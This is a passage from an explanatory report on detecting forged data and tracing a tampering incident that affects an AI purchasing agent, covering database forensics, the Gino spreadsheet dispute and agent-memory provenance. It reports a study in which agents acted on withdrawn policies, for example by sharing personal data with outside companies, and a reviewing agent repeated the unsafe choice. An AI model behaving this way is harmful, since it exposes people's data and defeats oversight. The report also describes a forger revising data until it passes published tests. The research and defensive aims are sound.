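Some of these correlations are too weak and others too strong, so a checker can't look only for missing ones. In the Claude dataset, 24 patients also received more therapy than the rules allowed for the length of their stay. An invariant check would catch those cases without statistics.

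Each model produced only one dataset, so the table doesn't show which model forges data best. It does suggest that checking the correlations between variables is a good way to detect invented data. But Momosaki and colleagues could recognise the wrong correlations only because they had the real ones, and a forger with the same data could include the real correlations in the prompt. In a company, the forger may well be an employee with access to years of genuine records.

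Another approach is to train software to recognise fabricated data. *TAB-AUDIT* (Huang, Peng and Qu, 2026) describes a detector for tables of results in papers on language technology. It uses the fact that AI models imitate headings better than numbers. Invented columns tended to be too tidy, with repeated values and smooth trends, and neighbouring figures were less likely to be linked by meaningful differences or percentages. At a false-positive rate of about 5%, the detector found 93% of the papers fabricated with GPT-4o, whose output it had been trained on, and 22% of those fabricated with GPT-5.2, a newer model. If one paper in 200 were fabricated with GPT-5.2, only about 2% of the detector's alarms would be correct.

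That drop supports the pessimistic view of forensic testing. *Scientific slop* (2026) describes forensic work as "an arms race it is structurally positioned to lose", because a forger can easily generate plausible data, while checking it is slow and often requires raw files, instruments or biological samples. *Raw Data as the Verification Layer* (2026) cites a survey in which 250 scientists correctly distinguished real microscope images from AI-generated ones only 40 to 51% of the time. However, spotting a fake image by eye is a different task from testing thousands of numbers.

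A forger with a language model can probably defeat any fixed set of published tests by running them on each draft and revising the data until it passes. The tests are more useful when the forger doesn't know which relationships the investigator will examine, or can't see the data needed to imitate them. Many forgers also don't try very hard. The last-digit test was already decades old and the German test centres could have looked it up, but it still led the health authority to 18 centres it had not suspected.

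That is a reason for the purchasing agent's company to favour reconciliation with outside records. A forger can use a language model to invent a year of plausible supplier invoices, but can't make them agree with a haulage firm's delivery records without a copy of those records.

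## How can investigators find what was changed, when, and what it affected?

An alarm usually concerns a single record. Suppose a supplier phones on 20 June about an unpaid invoice, and the company finds that its purchasing agent sent the money to an unknown account. The company has to find the other 49 altered records, work out when the intruder changed them, and trace the decisions that relied on them. Staff should first stop automatic payments and copy the database, its logs and the agent's memory. They should make these copies before correcting the table, because corrections can overwrite evidence.

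### Finding the altered records

Suppose the company still has a copy of the table from 1 January. If both versions have a Merkle tree, which combines the records' hashes in pairs up to a single root, a program can compare the trees from the top down:

1. It compares the two roots. If they match, the tables are identical.
2. If the roots differ, it compares the two hashes directly below them.
3. It ignores any branch whose hashes match, because every record beneath it is the same. In the other branches it keeps going down until it reaches individual records.

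With one altered record among 10,000, this takes 29 comparisons. With 50, it takes at most 927. The program still has to hash all 10,000 current records to build today's tree, so the method saves little when both copies are on the same machine. It helps more when they are on different computers, which exchange about 30 kilobytes of hashes instead of the whole table. Each supplier also needs a fixed position in the tree. Otherwise, one new supplier could shift all the records after it, and nearly every branch would differ.

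The January root should come from an external anchor, in case the intruder also altered the old copy. The program will also list every legitimate change since January, and staff will have to set those aside.

### Dating the change

If the company has kept a copy from every night since 1 January, it can date each edit by repeatedly halving the period in which the edit could have been made. Suppose the supplier's account number is right in the first copy and wrong in the copy from 20 June. An investigator checks the middle copy, from 27 March, and finds the right number, so the change came later. The copy from 8 May has the wrong number, so the change came between those two dates. After at most eight checks, the investigator knows that it came between two consecutive copies, say those from 10 and 11 April. If many of the 50 edits date from the same night, the investigator can look up who was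 logged in then.

This search works only if the false number stayed in place. Suppose the intruder also used it in February and restored the true number in March. The copy from 27 March looks right, so the search moves on to later dates and never finds the February payments. Checking all 171 copies of the record avoids this problem, and a program can do it in seconds. But it still can't detect an intruder who enters the false number on the morning of a payment and restores the true one before the nightly copy.

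*Forensic Analysis of Database Tampering*, by Pavlou and Snodgrass, addresses these questions for databases that never erase anything. In its design, each change adds a new version of a row, and the software adds the hash of each transaction to a hash chain. An outside notary service regularly records the latest hash. A separate validation program periodically rehashes the whole database and compares the result with the notary's record. A mismatch shows that someone altered the database, but not what they changed or when.

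To narrow this down, they draw a "corruption diagram" with two axes. One shows when the tampering took place. The other shows "where" it took place, measured by when the database first stored the altered data. Pavlou and Snodgrass (2013), in *Generalizing Database Forensics*, give an example with a notarisation every two days and a validation every six:

- When: the tampering happened between the last successful validation and the first failed one, a window of six days.
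- Where: the program rehashes the data from the beginning up to each notarisation in turn. The first mismatch shows that the database stored the altered data in the two days before that notarisation.

An investigator might learn, for example, that someone tampered between 13 and 18 June with a record that the company had saved on 3 or 4 March. More frequent checks narrow these date ranges but take more work. Pavlou and Snodgrass therefore score each method by adding the number of notarisations and validations to the area of the uncertain region in the diagram. If the intruder changed a record's timestamp as well as its contents, the region becomes much larger.

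A single chain of hashes can locate only the oldest altered data, because every later hash fails too. The a3D algorithm adds shorter chains arranged as a binary tree, so it can find several altered places without flagging unaltered ones. *The Tiled Bitmap Forensic Analysis Algorithm* (Pavlou and Snodgrass, 2010) describes another method, which lists every place where the tampering could be. Work from 2013 also divides the data by storage page or by column, so an investigator could learn that the edits affected account numbers and not prices.

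These methods are for edits that bypass the database's normal procedures. An edit through the ordinary screen creates a new timestamped version of the row, which the investigator can look up. Pavlou and Snodgrass acknowledge that validation misses a change if the intruder reverses it before the next check. They don't count this as corruption, because the database ends up in a legitimate state. That is reasonable for an archive, but an agent that read the false number before the reversal may already have paid the intruder.

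### Traces outside the table

Most databases keep a transaction log of recent changes so they can recover from a crash. This log may show when a row changed and which program changed it. An intruder with administrator rights can delete the log or switch off auditing beforehand. But even administrators have little control over how the database arranges its data on disk, as *Establishing Independent Audit Mechanisms for Database Management Systems* points out.

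A database stores its rows in blocks called pages. When someone updates or deletes a row, the old version often stays in its page until the software needs the space. *Database Forensic Analysis with DBCarver* (Wagner, Rasin and colleagues, 2017) lists reconstructing deleted data as one use of these remains. *Carving database storage to detect and trace security breaches* describes a method that compares the logs with the data actually on disk and in memory. If a page holds an old account number but no log entry records its replacement, someone may have tampered with the log.

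An intruder can also edit the database's files without going through the database software. *ODSA* proposes checking the indexes, which are separate sorted lists that the software uses to find rows quickly. After such an edit, the table may have a new account number while the index still lists the old one. A busy database reuses its storage pages, so an edit made in April may have left no trace by June.

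### Moved rows in a spreadsheet

Spreadsheets keep hidden records too. The best-known example comes from Data Colada, a blog by the behavioural scientists Uri Simonsohn (who also investigated Sanna and Smeesters), Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson. Their post *Data Falsificada (Part 1)* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2023) examined a 2010 experiment with 101 participants. The experiment seemed to show that people claimed lower travel expenses when they signed an honesty pledge at the top of a form ($5.27 on average) than when they signed at the bottom ($9.62).

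The rows were sorted by experimental group and then by participant number, with a few exceptions. In the two signature groups, six rows were out of order and two others shared a participant number and personal details. These eight rows showed a very large effect in the predicted direction.

An Excel file is a bundle of smaller files, one of which lists the order in which Excel calculates the formulas. If someone types formulas into rows 1 to 10 and then drags row 7 down to row 12, Excel may still calculate it between rows 6 and 8, so the list can show where a row used to be. Row 70 of the experiment's file belonged to participant 7, in the group that signed at the bottom. But Excel calculated it between rows 3 and 4, which belonged to participants 3 and 10 in the control group, who signed nothing. Participant 7 would fit there in numerical order, so Uri and colleagues concluded that someone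 had moved the row out of the control group. They found similar signs for most of the other misplaced rows, although one seemed to have moved only within its group, and they couldn't explain every oddity in the file.

Data Colada's writers accused Francesca Gino, then a professor at Harvard Business School, of falsifying the data, which she denies. They said she was the only one of the paper's authors to have handled this study's data. In *Refutation of Data Colada Claims about the 2012 PNAS Paper*, Gino argues that sorting, filling in formulas or Excel's own optimizations can all change the calculation order. By her count, 67 of the 101 rows were out of place in that order, including six of the ten rows with duplicate or misplaced numbers (60%) and 61 of the other 91 (67%). She suggests that assistants typed in the data from stacks of paper forms, some of which were in the wrong order.

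By those counts, a disturbed calculation order is just as common in unsuspicious rows, so it is useless as an alarm. But the argument about row 70 relied on exactly which rows had been next to it. Misplaced forms wouldn't explain why Excel calculated that row among the control group, though Excel's own reordering might. Microsoft's *Excel Calculation Chain Metadata* confirms that editing or calculating can reorder the list, and that different combinations of edits can produce the same list. The list therefore supports the suspicion that someone moved the rows but can't prove it.

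Better evidence came from an earlier file that a research assistant had supplied. *Exhibits 3, 4, and 5* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2023) summarises a comparison by a forensic firm that Harvard hired. The firm matched the participant number and group for 90 of the 101 rows, and the 11 it couldn't match included all eight participant numbers that Data Colada had flagged. Eight numbers picked at random would all be among those 11 only about once in a billion tries. Row order can't reveal a value that someone typed over in place, and the firm also found unexplained changes in 52% of the responses, many more than the row order had suggested.

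### Deciding which copy is right

In a different study by Gino and two co-authors, Harvard's investigators compared the published file with the responses on the survey company's website and found 168 altered rows. Gino suggested that someone might have tampered with the website's copy instead. Simmons (2024), in *Harvard's Gino Report Reveals How A Dataset Was Altered*, tested this by comparing participants' ratings of an event with the words they had written about it. One participant wrote that the event felt "dirty", and their rating for feeling dirty was the highest on the scale in the website's copy but the lowest in the published file. Across 104 rows with altered ratings, the ratings agreed with the words in the website's copy and contradicted them in the published file. This strongly suggests that the website's copy was the correct one. The company could similarly use an old invoice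 to decide which of two account numbers is right.

Timestamps can help too, especially when a computer keeps several. *Metadata Falsificada* (Simonsohn, 2026) describes a dispute over a file that Gino said in 2023 would support the published results of the honesty-pledge experiment. Harvard had copied Gino's laptop in 2021 and again in 2024, and only the second copy contained this version of the file. Excel recorded the file's last change in September 2023, but the laptop's file system recorded it in July 2010. According to Simonsohn, saving a file updates both dates and copying it updates only the file-system date, so the file-system date should never be the earlier one. Harvard's expert concluded that someone had backdated the file. The laptop's system log also showed that the file arrived from a USB drive in September 2023. Gino has sworn that the file is genuine, that it came from materials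 stored in a former office, and that nobody acting for Gino backdated it.

Even unusually detailed traces can leave the question of who changed the data in dispute for years. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025. In November 2026 a federal judge ruled for Harvard on all eight claims in Gino's lawsuit but stressed that the ruling did not decide whether Gino had committed misconduct (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino's Claims, Averting Trial*). Gino has asked the judge to reconsider one claim, and Harvard's counterclaim over the disputed file is still pending (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026, *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*).

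### Which decisions used the false value?

Once the investigators know that an account number was false from 11 April to 20 June, they can follow its provenance links forwards. Suppose 14 of the agent's runs read the record in that period. Six of those runs paid invoices, five only answered questions, and three saved notes about the supplier in the agent's memory. The investigators then search for runs that read those notes, and find that one produced a quarterly summary, which another agent relied on when it raised the supplier's credit limit. They repeat the search until they find nothing new.

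The result is a list of decisions that the false value could have affected, including some that it did not affect. The list will be incomplete if nobody logged what the agent read.

Marking the original record as withdrawn may not end its influence. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested five agent-memory systems. In each of nine scenarios, the memory held an old policy that allowed something harmful, such as sending personal data to outside companies, and its replacement, which forbade it. Nine models then chose between a safe and an unsafe action, ten times per scenario.

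The researchers either wrote the withdrawal directly into the memory or supplied plain text about the new policy, leaving the system to detect that it replaced the old one.

| System | After a direct withdrawal | Withdrawals noticed from plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Graphiti | Still returned the old policy | 4 of 9 |
| mem0, usual settings | Hid the old policy | 0 of 9 |
| mem0, set to return expired entries | Still returned the old policy | 0 of 9 |
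| langmem | Deleted the old policy | 0 of 9 |
| cognee | Deleted the old policy | 0 of 9 |
| Zep | Can't accept one | 6 of 9, but it doesn't tell the agent's software |

When a directly withdrawn policy was still retrieved, it always ranked above its replacement, and the agents took the unsafe action in 43% of 1,620 trials. The agents saw only the text of each policy, with no sign that one had expired. Telling them to ignore outdated facts reduced the rate only to 37%, while filtering out withdrawn entries before the agents read them reduced it to zero.

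The filter stopped working once an agent had saved its own conclusion. Shen and colleagues took runs on Graphiti in which the first agent had chosen the unsafe action, stored that decision in the memory, and gave related tasks to three later agents in turn. When the decision was stored as an explicit record, the later agents still chose the unsafe action in 72 to 83% of runs with the filter on, because the filter removed the old policy but the decision based on it looked like a current entry. When the decision was added through Graphiti's ordinary text process, the rate was 8 to 13%, mainly because Graphiti kept only 6% of the decisions as current entries.

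Having a second agent review the choice was also a poor check. Without the filter, a reviewing agent that read the same memory repeated the unsafe choice in 341 of 354 runs. Filtering what every agent read from memory prevented this entirely.

The withdrawn entries in this study were genuine old policies, not planted falsehoods, and the researchers wrote the scenarios. The unsafe choice was also much rarer when the agent's instructions forbade it (13%, compared with 81% in the other scenarios), although the two groups of scenarios differed in other ways. The percentages therefore don't predict what effect a false account number would have. But the software would treat a note based on a false account number the same way, as a current entry that nobody has withdrawn.

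### Why restoring a backup is not enough

The simplest repair is to restore an old copy of the table. But if the company keeps only 30 nightly copies, all of them contain the false number, because the intruder entered it 70 days before anyone noticed. By dating the edit, the company can work out how far back it has to go, and it can use an external anchor to check whether a copy from before the edit is intact.

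It is better to restore only the 50 altered records, because restoring the whole table from 10 April would also undo ten weeks of legitimate changes, and then to confirm each restored record with the supplier, who may have changed banks since. Deleting the altered records is not enough, because the original values would still be missing. Uri and colleagues illustrate this with rolls of a die. If someone changes every six to a one and an investigator removes those ones, the average is still too low because the sixes are missing. Similarly, if an intruder raises the cheapest supplier's price and the company deletes that record, the agent will still buy from a more expensive supplier.

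Restoring the supplier table also does not fix the agent's memory. The company has to delete or correct the three notes, the quarterly summary and the raised credit limit separately, or the agent may write the false number back into the clean table. Restoring the memory to 10 April would remove the notes, but also everything useful the agent had learned since then. If nobody recorded which entries came from the false record, restoring the whole memory may still be the only safe choice.

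### Replaying the agent's runs

A recording of each run makes this work much easier because it shows the account number that the agent received, even if that was a false number the intruder removed before the nightly copy. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes experimental software that records an agent's exchanges with its model and tools, then seals each run with a signature, a trusted timestamp and an entry in a Merkle-tree log. The software also links the runs, so an investigator can trace what a given record affected. In a graph with 10 million links, 99% of searches that followed the links five steps took under 50 milliseconds.

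The software can also replay a run using the model's recorded responses to show how the agent reached its decision, even if the model has since changed. In tests, the replays never contacted a live model, but only 2 of 10 runs that used tools could finish, because the software didn't yet supply the tools' recorded responses. The recordings included every expected model call, but only about 65% of the kinds of evidence that the tests called for. Someone who holds the signing key can seal a false recording.

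To learn what the agent would have done with the right data, the company has to correct the value and run the model again several times, because its answers vary. Replaying recorded responses can't show this. If a price was 3% too high, for example, the company needs the new runs to find out whether the agent would otherwise have chosen a different supplier. A false account number doesn't require them, since the money clearly went to the wrong place.
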